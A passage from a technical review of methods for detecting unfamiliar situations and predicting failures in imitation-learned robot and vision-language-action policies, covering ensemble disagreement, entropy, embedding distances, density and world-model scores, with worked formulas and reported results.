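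Designers can also vary the loss function or the network's structure across the ensemble. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) obtains an ensemble without extra training. It uses a reinforcement-learning agent that already has a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a value function, which estimates future reward. The agent can estimate a state's value directly with the value function, or it can simulate k steps, add up the predicted rewards and add the estimated value of the state it reaches. If both components were correct, every k would give the same answer, so the spread across k is a sign of error. A policy cloned from demonstrations usually has neither component, so this method can't be applied to it.

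Dropout at test time, as in DropoutDAgger, needs only one trained network. The network processes the same input many times with different units switched off, and the score is the variance of its outputs. These repeated passes are the method's main computational burden. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which would weight every setting of the network's parameters by how well it explains the data.

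Djupskås and colleagues found that this variance hardly changed between the data and the gap. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, whose uncertainty widened in the gap as it should. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points around an empty disc, the dropout network made large errors inside the disc, but its variance was no higher there. Combining dropout networks from several seeds made the uncertainty widen, but this requires training an ensemble, which dropout was meant to avoid.

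A likely reason is that the designer usually sets the share of units that dropout switches off. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already objected that a rate set by hand does not depend on the training data, as a sensible approximation to Bayesian inference must. The 2025 tests used small networks and simple functions, and Djupskås and colleagues do not reject dropout outright, but a score that stays flat across a gap in the data is a poor measure of familiarity.

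### Perturbing the weights of one VLA

Training and running several copies of a large VLA is expensive, and many VLAs were trained without dropout. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make the extra members by slightly changing the weights of a single trained model, in most of their tests π0.5. For a weight matrix W that takes d inputs, a variant uses

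W′ = W + (σ/√d) · A Bᵀ

Here A and B are matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each, and σ sets the strength of the change. This low-rank form saves memory because A and B together would have about 262,000 entries, compared with about 4.2 million in a full 2,048 by 2,048 matrix.

The changes go into the part of π0.5 that interprets the images and the instruction, in every layer except the first. At each decision, the original policy and four variants produce one chunk of actions apiece, starting from the same random noise. The score is the variance across the five chunks, averaged over the actions in the chunk and then over the last five decisions. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions. The random matrices stay fixed for a whole rollout, so each variant behaves like one consistent policy.

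Lee and Har tested this on 6,000 rollouts, in 12 groups, of the shifted LIBERO tasks that Zhou and colleagues designed. The average AUROC was 0.866. Keeping the weights fixed and varying the random noise instead gave 0.814, and did worse in all 12 groups.

Perturbation's advantage over action-chunk entropy, a score computed from samples of one unchanged policy, is much less certain. Entropy averaged 0.843 and beat perturbation in six of the 12 groups. Most of the difference between their averages comes from one group with moved objects, where entropy scored 0.428, worse than chance, and perturbation scored 0.640. Without that group, perturbation averages 0.886 and entropy averages 0.880.

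The method needs no further training, but it requires choosing σ. Lee and Har chose it by checking how well the score separated failures from successes, which requires some examples of failure. The right value was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation but 0.1 for a version fine-tuned on a real arm that puts a cup in a box. On the arm, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40, although this check included only 10 failures.

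If σ is too small, the variants are nearly copies of the original. If it is too large, they may no longer fit the demonstrations, and their spread then partly measures damage to the network. With σ at 0.1, the score reached 0.862 on 50 rollouts with a cup of a new colour. A novelty detector that used the policy's embeddings reached 0.948.

Each decision takes five passes through the model instead of one, though using just one variant alongside the original gave an average of 0.852 in simulation. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) is another attempt to avoid an ensemble. It approximates the range of weights compatible with the training data and calculates how that range affects the velocities in a flow-matching policy.

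### When the demonstrations contain two valid manoeuvres

Separating aleatoric from epistemic variance requires each member's mean. When a policy samples its actions, a shortcut is to draw one action from each member and take the variance of the draws. On average, this gives the total variance, including the aleatoric part. At the familiar obstacle in the table, some members would happen to go left and others right, and the score would be as high as at the unfamiliar one.

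Lee and colleagues showed the problem in a simulation where an agent has to get past a circle and the demonstrations go round it on both sides. An ensemble's actions varied a lot where the two routes split, although the training data covered that point well. In training with an expert on call, the agent would keep asking for help there, even though either route is fine.

Networks trained with squared error fail in the opposite way. If they all average steering left and steering right, they agree on driving straight at the obstacle, so doubt is low. EnsembleDAgger assumes one preferred action, which excludes such cases.

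Lee and Har start every member from the same random noise, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. Near the boundary between the two routes, a tiny change in the weights can make the same noise produce a right pass instead of a left pass.

Averaging many draws from each member before comparing them would remove the sampling noise but also hide real differences. Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and one member steers 10 degrees left or right with equal probability while another always steers straight. Both have a mean steering angle of zero, so the variance of the means is zero, even though the second member hits the obstacle. A reliable comparison has to cover the whole distribution of actions.

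Lee and colleagues use a single diffusion policy instead of an ensemble. Their method adds noise to the action the policy has just generated, has the policy predict that noise, and measures the error. They treat an error well above the usual level on the training data as a sign of unfamiliarity.

### Comparing velocity fields

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ensemble and compares whole distributions. Its score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), applies to flow-matching policies, which use a velocity field u to turn random noise at s = 0 into a chunk of actions at s = 1.

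The standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Its average over all pairs of members is approximately an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty in its entropy form. Computing it directly would be too slow for long action chunks, but Römer and colleagues proved that for two flow-matching models

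KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

where E is the average over the points that the first model passes through. The proof has three steps:

1. At s = 0, both models have the same distribution of noise, so the divergence is zero.
2. As s increases, the divergence grows at the rate E[(u₁ − u₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂)], where ∇log p is the direction in which the model's probability density rises fastest in relative terms.
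3. If training joins noise to actions by straight lines, then ∇log p = (s·u − x)/(1 − s) at a point x. Both models use the same x, so it cancels, and the difference in ∇log p is s/(1 − s) times the difference in velocity.

Substituting the third step into the second and adding up the growth gives the formula.

In practice, one member generates a small batch of action chunks in ten steps. At each step, the squared difference between its velocity and the other member's velocity at the same point is multiplied by s/(1 − s), which is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last step. The members then swap roles, and the score is the average. If both members have learned to pass on the left and on the right equally often, their velocities match at every point and VFD is zero, however far apart the two manoeuvres are.

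The divergence also accounts for how much precision the situation requires. Suppose two members' steering angles follow bell curves centred on 0 and 4 degrees. The divergence is 0.5 if each curve has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and 8 if each has a standard deviation of 1 degree. Converting the angles to radians changes neither figure, so the exact divergence, unlike doubt, does not depend on the units. The ten-step estimate is only approximate.

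Römer and colleagues tested VFD on a small problem with two-peaked data and inputs drawn from a ring. The score was high away from the ring, where the trained models departed from the true distribution. On LIBERO tasks, VFD correlated more strongly with the success rate of SmolVLA, a 550-million-parameter VLA, than the plain distance between members' actions did (rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.50).

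Training a large policy twice from scratch would cost too much, so they fine-tuned one pre-trained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. Both members therefore start with the original policy's errors and may agree on them. VFD can also be high in a familiar state. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that diffusion policies can lose one of two demonstrated manoeuvres during training even when the data contain both equally often. If flow-matching members do the same, and one loses the ability to pass an obstacle on the left while the other loses the ability to pass it on the right, their velocity fields will differ there even though the demonstrations cover that obstacle well.

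SmolVLA takes 170 milliseconds to produce one chunk of actions on a fast graphics card. Römer and colleagues measured how much time each version of VFD added and how accurately it detected failures in 152 rollouts on a real arm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that do not, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Models compared | Action chunks | Steps compared | Added time | Balanced accuracy |
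|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned policies | 8 | 4 | 251 ms | 0.78 |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 8 | 4 | 89 ms | 0.73 |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 8 | 1 | 49 ms | 0.72 |
| Two fine-tuned policies | 1 | 1 | 32 ms | 0.70 |
| One policy and a copy with noise in its weights | 1 | 1 | 29 ms | 0.68 |

Using a second policy takes little extra computation at run time because the acting policy has to generate its actions anyway. The noisy copy avoids the need to fine-tune a second policy but saves hardly any time during the rollout. As in Lee and Har's experiments, the amount of noise matters. Accuracy fell below 0.46 with too much noise in the part that interprets images and language.

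The same group used VFD to decide which demonstrations to collect, in a method called SAVE. In each round, SAVE scores a pool of possible starting scenes and picks a task at random, favouring tasks with a high average score. An expert then gives a demonstration from that task's highest-scoring scene. Always taking the highest scores overall would concentrate the demonstrations on a few odd scenes. After 150 new demonstrations across three tasks on a real arm, the policy succeeded 47% of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than with the other selection methods.

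This is some evidence that VFD detects epistemic uncertainty, since extra demonstrations could not remove randomness. It is weaker evidence that VFD can rank situations within one task. Keller and colleagues found that a score's result on this kind of LIBERO test depends mostly on how well it separates tasks the demonstrations cover from tasks they don't. Their alternative, which uses the embeddings of a single policy, was up to about 50 times faster to compute than the ensemble scores.

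### Entropy across samples from one policy

Drawing many action chunks from one policy and measuring their spread needs no second model. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that the variance of such samples is nearly useless when there are several valid manoeuvres. They use action-chunk entropy (ACE) instead. For each future time step in the chunk, the computer divides the range of actions into cells, counts how many samples fall into each cell and calculates

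entropy = −Σ P(cell) · log₂ P(cell)

where P(cell) is the share of samples in that cell. The score is the sum over the time steps. (The entropy of the whole chunk at once would need far too many samples.)

If 16 of 32 samples fall in one cell on the left and 16 in one cell on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, no matter how far apart the cells are. If all 32 fall in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits. ACE therefore distinguishes a clear choice between two routes from aimless scatter. But it also rises with the number of good options: a robot that is equally likely to pick up any of four objects scores 2 bits even if it can pick up each one reliably. Römer, Kobras and colleagues accept that action uncertainty can be high for a while even in successful rollouts, and their alarm also requires an unusual observation.

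The score depends on the width of the cells. The later VFD experiments set this width to 3% of the range of the current samples, which worked better there than fixed cells. But because the cells then scale with the samples, samples that all lie within a millimetre can score as high as the same pattern stretched over 30 centimetres.

Other scores need only a single run of the flow. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) uses the curvature of the path from noise to action, which takes almost no extra computation. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) uses whether nearby paths converge or spread apart to measure how ambiguous the particular action being generated is. A set of samples instead shows how diverse all the policy's possible actions are.

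None of these scores compares the policy with another one that fits the same demonstrations. Keller and colleagues note that a single model's entropy cannot, by design, capture uncertainty about whether the model has learned the right function. If somebody has removed an object, a policy may still reach for its usual place in all 32 samples, giving an entropy close to zero. Still, entropy did nearly as well as weight perturbation in Lee and Har's simulations, so it often does rise in unfamiliar scenes. Keller and colleagues attribute this link to side effects of training, and it may not carry over from one policy to another. With FastWAM, a policy built on a video model, ACE was on average higher for tasks where the policy succeeded more often.

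## Measuring unfamiliarity by distance from the training data

When a policy keeps reaching for the place where a missing object usually sits, its actions give no warning, but the camera image differs from every image in the demonstrations. A coverage score measures this difference by comparing the new observation with the recorded ones, without comparing action predictions.

The comparison rarely uses raw pixels. Suppose a camera image has 100 by 100 pixels. If the light dims and every pixel's brightness falls by 10, the squared distance from the old image is 10,000 × 10², or 1,000,000. If a small cup moves and 200 pixels change by 50, the squared distance is only 500,000. The dimmer light counts as the larger change, although the cup's position matters far more for grasping.

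Most methods compare embeddings instead. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds one by averaging a VLA's internal activations separately for each of two cameras and for the instruction, then joining the three averages into a vector of 6,144 numbers. The paper uses these vectors to train a classifier on labelled failures. A coverage score can use the same kind of vector without needing any examples of failure.

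### Distance to the centre and to the nearest example

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the average training embedding, relative to how much the training embeddings vary in that direction. Computing it takes four steps:

1. Run the trained policy over the demonstrations and store the embedding of each observation.
2. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the stored embeddings.
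3. Add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, so that its inverse is numerically stable.
4. For each new embedding z, calculate

d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 in the training data. A new embedding that differs from the mean by 5 in only the first coordinate has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25. If it differs by 5 in only the second, the squared distance is 0.25, because the training data often vary that much in that coordinate. Once the mean μ and covariance Σ have been computed, measuring the distance of a new embedding doesn't require the training data, so the calculation takes the same amount of work however many demonstrations there were.

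The formula works best when the training embeddings form a single cloud. If the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, one coordinate of the embedding might be close to −10 in half of them and close to 10 in the rest. The mean is then 0 and the variance about 100, so a familiar embedding has a squared distance of about 1. An embedding at 0 has a squared distance of 0 and looks the most familiar, even though there are no demonstrations there.

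A nearest-neighbour score avoids this mistake. It is the distance to the closest stored embedding,

s(z) = minᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖

which is about 10 in the gap and close to 0 in either group. Designers often use the distance to the k-th closest embedding instead, so that one odd demonstration does not make everything around it look familiar. The drawback is that the computer has to store all the embeddings and search them at every decision. Grouping them into clusters and measuring the distance to the nearest cluster centre reduces the work.

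### Reconstruction error, density and random targets

Other scores come from an extra network that is trained on familiar data and tends to do worse on anything else. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an observation s into a short code and rebuilds it as ŝ. Its score is the reconstruction error, ‖s − ŝ‖². An autoencoder that has become good at copying images in general may also rebuild an unfamiliar scene well, which would give that scene a low score.

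A density model estimates the probability density p(z) of the training embeddings, and a new embedding z is scored by −log p(z). A convenient substitute is a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into embeddings like those in the training data. It can also run backwards, from an embedding to the noise that would have produced it. The score is then the squared length of that noise vector, which should be larger for unfamiliar embeddings. FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for imitation-learned policies, uses this approach. The length alone doesn't determine the exact density, which also depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space. Exact densities can mislead too, since density models sometimes assign high probability to anomalous data, as Ward, Ho and colleagues point out in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026).

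Random network distillation (RND) gives the extra network an arbitrary task. One network, g, keeps its random starting weights for good. A second network, f, trains on familiar data to reproduce g's outputs. The score is the remaining error,

s(o) = ‖f(h(o)) − g(h(o))‖₂

where h is the encoder that turns the observation o into an embedding. Training corrects f only on familiar observations, so its error tends to be larger elsewhere.

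Römer, Kobras and colleagues use RND in their failure detector, FIPER, with the policy's own encoder as h. They argue that anomalies in the policy's embeddings are better signs of failure than anomalies in the raw observations. Reusing the encoder also lets f learn from a small dataset. They make f slightly larger than g so that it can match g closely on familiar data. FIPER sums the score over several recent decisions, because a policy can often cope with a brief anomaly.

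RND was originally a way to reward reinforcement-learning agents for exploring. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object that its score is hard to interpret because the error has no natural unit and falls at a rate that depends on the details of training as an agent revisits a state. They wanted a score that behaves like one divided by the number of visits.

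### Counting with random signs

For their Coin-Flip Network, they assign each training example its own random vector of d signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. They then train a network f to predict these signs from the examples, using squared error as the loss. The network can only memorise the signs, because they carry no information about the examples. How well it memorises them shows how often a pattern occurred.

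Suppose the same pattern occurs n times, with sign vectors c₁ to cₙ. The network has to give the same output each time, and the output with the smallest squared error is the mean of the n vectors. For one coordinate, the expected square of that mean is

E[f²] = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[cᵢcⱼ]

When i and j are the same, cᵢcⱼ is the square of a sign, which is always 1. There are n such terms. When i and j differ, the two signs are independent and each averages zero, so the term is zero. The double sum is therefore n, and

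E[f²] = n/n² = 1/n

Averaging over the d coordinates gives E[‖f‖²/d] = 1/n. For example, suppose a pattern occurs three times with four signs each:

| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 | Sign 3 | Sign 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Second occurrence | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Third occurrence | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |

The squares of the means are 1/9, 1/9, 1 and 1/9. Their average is exactly 1/3, though other draws of the signs would give a different figure. Using more signs reduces this noise. For a pattern that occurs many times, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 140% of its value with one sign to about 18% with 64.

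Embeddings of camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a network that could memorise every sign would give a score of 1 for every training example. The method works because a real network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so n acts as an effective count of similar examples. How similar examples must be to be counted together depends on the network's size and how long it trains.

The link with the Mahalanobis distance is close. If f is a single linear layer and the training embeddings vary in every direction, the expected score is

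zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z

where each row of Z is a training embedding. This is the Mahalanobis formula measured from the origin instead of the mean, divided by the number of examples.

Lobel and colleagues found that the network's output tends to be close to zero for a state very different from any it has trained on, which would suggest a huge visit count. To correct this, they add the output of a second, frozen random network, scaled so that its average square is 1. A new state then starts with a score of about 1, and training removes the added output where there are data.

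### Why the count depends on the step of the task

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a Coin-Flip Network to the frozen embeddings of a VLA and trains it on successful demonstrations, with 64 signs per example. The network also receives the current step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but may mean that the grasp failed if the robot has already lifted its arm. A count that ignored the step would include the many open grippers from the start of the demonstrations, so the failed grasp would look familiar.

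The network takes the step number as a learned vector and a fraction that rises from 0 to 1 over 256 steps. It uses both to rescale and shift the embedding before predicting the signs, so the score reflects how many similar observations the demonstrations contain at about the same step. Huang, Gu and colleagues then use a small set of labelled successes and failures to convert the score into a probability of success. Removing the step number made those probabilities less accurate in most of their tests.

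A step number is only a rough guide to progress. A robot that starts slowly may do everything correctly but later than in the demonstrations, and its score may rise for that reason alone. Among successful rollouts, those with higher scores took longer to succeed. Huang, Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the score tracks difficulty, but a mismatch in timing could produce the same pattern.

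The method also explicitly assumes that, at a given step of a given task, a rollout with more support in the successful demonstrations is at least as likely to succeed as one with less. This is EnsembleDAgger's argument applied to a VLA's embeddings, with the step held fixed. Lobel and colleagues added a frozen random network to their method, but Huang, Gu and colleagues describe no counterpart to it. If the output of Huang, Gu and colleagues' network also shrinks far from the demonstrations, some very unfamiliar observations could receive low scores.

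### The variance of a Gaussian process

Menda and colleagues used a Gaussian process as the standard for judging their ensembles, because its variance grows with distance from the data. Keller and colleagues calculate that variance directly on the embeddings of a trained policy. Their kernel-variance head measures the similarity of two embeddings with

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ℓ sets how quickly it falls. If Z is the set of stored training embeddings, the score of a new embedding z is

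u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here k(z, Z) lists the similarities between z and each stored embedding, K holds the similarities among the stored embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant called the ridge. The first term, which is always 1, is the variance before the model has any data. The second term is how much the data reduce that variance.

With one training point at distance r, and ignoring the ridge, K is just 1 and the formula becomes

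u = 1 − k² = 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

| Distance from the training point | Similarity k | Score u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half a bandwidth | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| One bandwidth | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Two bandwidths | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The effects of several training points on the score are not additive. Suppose z lies one bandwidth from a single training point, so its score is 0.63. Adding a second point one bandwidth away on the opposite side lowers the score to 0.35. Adding a near-copy of the first point instead leaves the score close to 0.63, because the copy provides almost no new information. The nearest-neighbour distance is one bandwidth in all three cases.

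The formula does not include actions, so the score stays low at a familiar obstacle that experts pass on either side. It also stays low wherever demonstrations exist but the policy has failed to learn from them.

Keller and colleagues built two versions of the head for SmolVLA. One uses the output of the part that interprets the images and the instruction. The other uses the last hidden layer of the part that produces the actions, which requires running most of the flow again. Both versions first whiten the embeddings, rescaling them so that they vary about equally in every direction. Ordinary distance between whitened embeddings is a form of Mahalanobis distance, so the head uses that measure's scaling but compares embeddings with individual examples, as the nearest-neighbour score does.

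Over 15 rounds of collecting demonstrations and fine-tuning, the first version took about 15 GPU-minutes in total, compared with about 15 GPU-hours for a two-policy ensemble. Around four of those hours went on pre-training the second policy, and the rest on fine-tuning it and calculating the scores. Neither figure includes training the policy that acts, which took about 37 minutes per round. Including it brings the totals to about 9.5 hours and 24 hours, so the whole process takes about two and a half times as much GPU time with the ensemble. The second version took about 12 minutes per round because it runs part of the policy again.

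In these tests the heads held about 1,500 training embeddings. Exact calculation requires a lot of computation for large datasets, because doubling the number of embeddings multiplies the work of the main step by eight. Keller and colleagues used up to about 10,000 embeddings and suggest approximations for larger sets. The heads were competitive with ensemble scores at ranking tasks by success rate, but Keller and colleagues did not compare them with distance or density scores that require equally little computation. It is therefore unclear how much the Gaussian process adds to a plain Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

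### Prediction errors of a world model

A single image may look normal while the robot's movement is going wrong. World-model scores look for such cases by predicting what should happen next:

1. Train a world model on successful runs to predict the next embedding from recent observations and actions.
2. During a rollout, predict the next embedding, ẑ, and wait for the actual one, z.
3. Use the prediction error, ‖ẑ − z‖², as the score.

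Some steps are hard to predict even in normal operation, such as the moment a dropped cable lands. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) therefore divides the world model's prediction error by the standard deviation the model predicts for it. An error of 2 centimetres becomes 1 if the predicted standard deviation is 2 centimetres, and 10 if it is 0.2 centimetres. The method then measures the Mahalanobis distance between the scaled errors and those from reference runs.

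Ward and colleagues instead use the predicted standard deviation itself as a score. They expect it to grow when the recent history is unlike the training data. If it does, dividing a score by it would shrink that score in the situations a monitor should flag. In a simulated task where a policy pushes a T-shaped block, their score generally rose when they changed the block's colour and when they reduced its friction, a change that can't be seen in any single image.

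They also compared several scores on recordings of a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, using four surgical training tasks, two of them simulated. Their own method runs a flow-matching world model backwards to measure how unusual the observed embedding is, given the preceding images and commands.

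| Score | Cable handling: accuracy | Surgical tasks: failures detected | Surgical tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, backward flow | – | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| World model, prediction error | 87.9% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| World model, predicted uncertainty | 92.0% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Density of single observations | 89.3% | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | – | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Nearest safe embedding | 66.4% | – | – |
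| Reconstruction error | 61.0% | – | – |

(The surgical figures are for the camera on the robot's wrist.)

The cable test had only 16 recordings, seven normal and nine failed, so each recording changes a result by about 6 percentage points, and the top three scores are effectively tied. The nearest-embedding and reconstruction scores used an autoencoder trained on the cable data, while the world model used a large pre-trained image encoder. The comparison therefore can't show whether one score did better than another because of its method or its embedding. A technician controlled the robot remotely, so the test did not include failures of a learned policy.

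The surgical test used learned policies and had 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. Predicted uncertainty ranked first in the cable test but last in this one. Huang, Cai and colleagues explain that uncertainty describes the forecast and does not reflect what then happened, while prediction error penalises harmless variation around a single forecast. Their model also does not output a standard deviation, so they had to use the spread of 16 samples as the uncertainty score instead. A score's name is therefore a poor guide to how a particular version will perform.

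A frozen camera shows the advantage of including time. Every repeated frame is familiar, so the density score detected one of ten such failures and RND none. The backward-flow score detected nine, because the image did not change as the commands said it should. A version without the commands detected only two. (Huang, Cai and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for a simple sensor fault like this.)

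The same property can hide a scene that was abnormal from the start. When the researchers placed objects in unusual positions, the backward-flow score detected three of 20 failures through a fixed camera, and the density score detected 19. One likely reason is that a strange scene can still change normally from one moment to the next.

All of these models learn only what success looks like, so they cannot distinguish between kinds of failure. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) trains a second predictive model on failures and sets a threshold for each model, to separate known failures from new anomalies. This requires examples of failure, and coverage scores are meant to work without them.

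### Feature distance combined with action consistency

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether the policy keeps to its plan. The distance uses the activations just before the final layer of a VLA. In a flow-matching policy, these activations also depend on the random starting noise, so the same image could get a different score each time. *VLA-FAIL* therefore uses one fixed noise sample for all training and test observations.

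The policy has a separate set of activations for each future action in a chunk. Each set gets its own mean and covariance, and the score is the largest of the resulting distances:

s = maxⱼ (fⱼ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (fⱼ − μⱼ)

where j is the position in the chunk. Pooling all positions into one mean and covariance made detection worse, perhaps because planning a distant action requires different features from planning the next one.

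The consistency check compares overlapping chunks. A robot usually carries out only the first part of a chunk before the policy produces another, so two plans exist for the same future steps. The score is the average difference between the planned gripper positions, divided by how far the gripper moves in the new plan. A 1-centimetre difference scores 0.1 during a 10-centimetre movement and 0.5 during a 2-centimetre one. Heavy smoothing over time keeps a single change of plan from raising an alarm. The check doesn't use the training data, so it measures the policy's instability and only indirectly its unfamiliarity with the scene.

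The combined detector, VLA-FAIL, raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested it with π0.5 and a smaller VLA, X-VLA, on six real tasks with roughly 80 rollouts each, and on LIBERO-Plus. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. A perfect detector has an area of 1.

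| Score | Real tasks, X-VLA | Real tasks, π0.5 | LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Action consistency | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

(The real-task figures are plain averages over the six tasks.)

Action consistency alone did slightly better than its combination with feature distance in every column. The arguments for adding feature distance are faster detection and better results on particular tasks. Seligmann and colleagues also measured detection time on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values mean earlier and more precise alarms. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, the combination scored 0.18 and action consistency alone scored 0.27. With π0.5, the combination brought no gain (0.47, compared with 0.46 for action consistency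 alone).

Feature distance helped when a robot kept retrying the same movement or fell back on a default action, because its plans were then consistent but wrong. In a drawer task with X-VLA, adding feature distance to the consistency score raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.83 to 0.91. In a kitchen task with π0.5, however, the area fell from 0.99 to 0.74. An alarm that either score can trigger also produces the false alarms of both.

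The combination needs about an hour of preparation on the training data, then adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision. RND and a density score, calculated from the same activations, did no better on average than the Mahalanobis distance on the detection-time measure, and both needed extra training. VLA-FAIL can still miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the policy's features and plans may both look normal.

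### How the representation decides what is near

A distance can reflect only the differences that the embedding preserves. Keller and colleagues tested this by attaching separate kernel-variance heads to different parts of SmolVLA. Each "raw" head reads one input before the network mixes it with the others. The two whole-policy heads read the mixed representations, one from the part that interprets the inputs and one from the part that produces actions. The researchers then altered the starting observations and calculated the AUROC for distinguishing altered observations from unaltered ones, regardless of whether the policy later failed.

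| Change | Raw instruction | Raw wrist image | Raw robot state | Whole policy, input part | Whole policy, action part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction translated into German | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One typo in the instruction | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Mild noise on both images | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Reported gripper position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
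| Instruction from another task, its objects absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the instruction and the scene each appeared in training, but not together, so only a representation that combines the two can reveal the mismatch. By contrast, a head that takes only the robot's state as input easily detects the error in the gripper's position. The whole-policy head for the input part does not detect it, probably because only eight of that head's 2,888 input values describe the state.

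Running several heads would cover both cases and show which input is odd, so an operator could check the wrist camera or rephrase the instruction. But each extra head is another source of false alarms. For example, a head whose only input is the instruction detects a single typo perfectly, even though the typo may not change what the robot does.

The choice of sensor matters as much as the choice of layer. In the surgical tests, the backward-flow score detected 95.6% of failures with the wrist camera but only 46.2% with the fixed camera, which shows less of the contact between tool and object. Several of the undetected failures involved a poor grip on a needle or ring.

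Embeddings from the policy itself are useful because training shaped them for choosing actions, so they may discard irrelevant differences such as the colour of a wall. But they may also discard differences that matter. If every demonstration used the same kind of cup, the policy never needed to represent how slippery a cup is, so a wet cup may have almost the same embedding as a dry one, and no distance formula can recover the difference.

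## Why deep networks can treat new inputs as familiar

When a wet cup has almost the same embedding as a dry one, every score calculated from that embedding stays low. Several other mechanisms can keep a score low on an input unlike the training data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and generators, because test pictures of a completely different kind are easy to find for them. Researchers had described the main mechanisms before 2025, and work since then has mostly examined whether larger models and better embeddings remove them.

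### Confidence that rises far from the data

A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns one number per class (a logit) into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence, and low confidence is the simplest sign of an unfamiliar input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this sign fails for ReLU networks, a common type. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence close to 100%.

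These networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has four steps:

1. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The units therefore divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own linear function.
2. The multiples αx of an input x lie on a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Beyond some value of α, it stays in one region for good.
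3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constant. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α.
4. The softmax depends on the exponentials of the gaps between logits, so the confidence in that class tends to 1.

With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was 8.1 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. Scaled images exceed the valid brightness range, so the theorem does not strictly apply to real pictures. But when the researchers forced the scaled images back into that range, at least 98.7% still received a confidence above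 95%.

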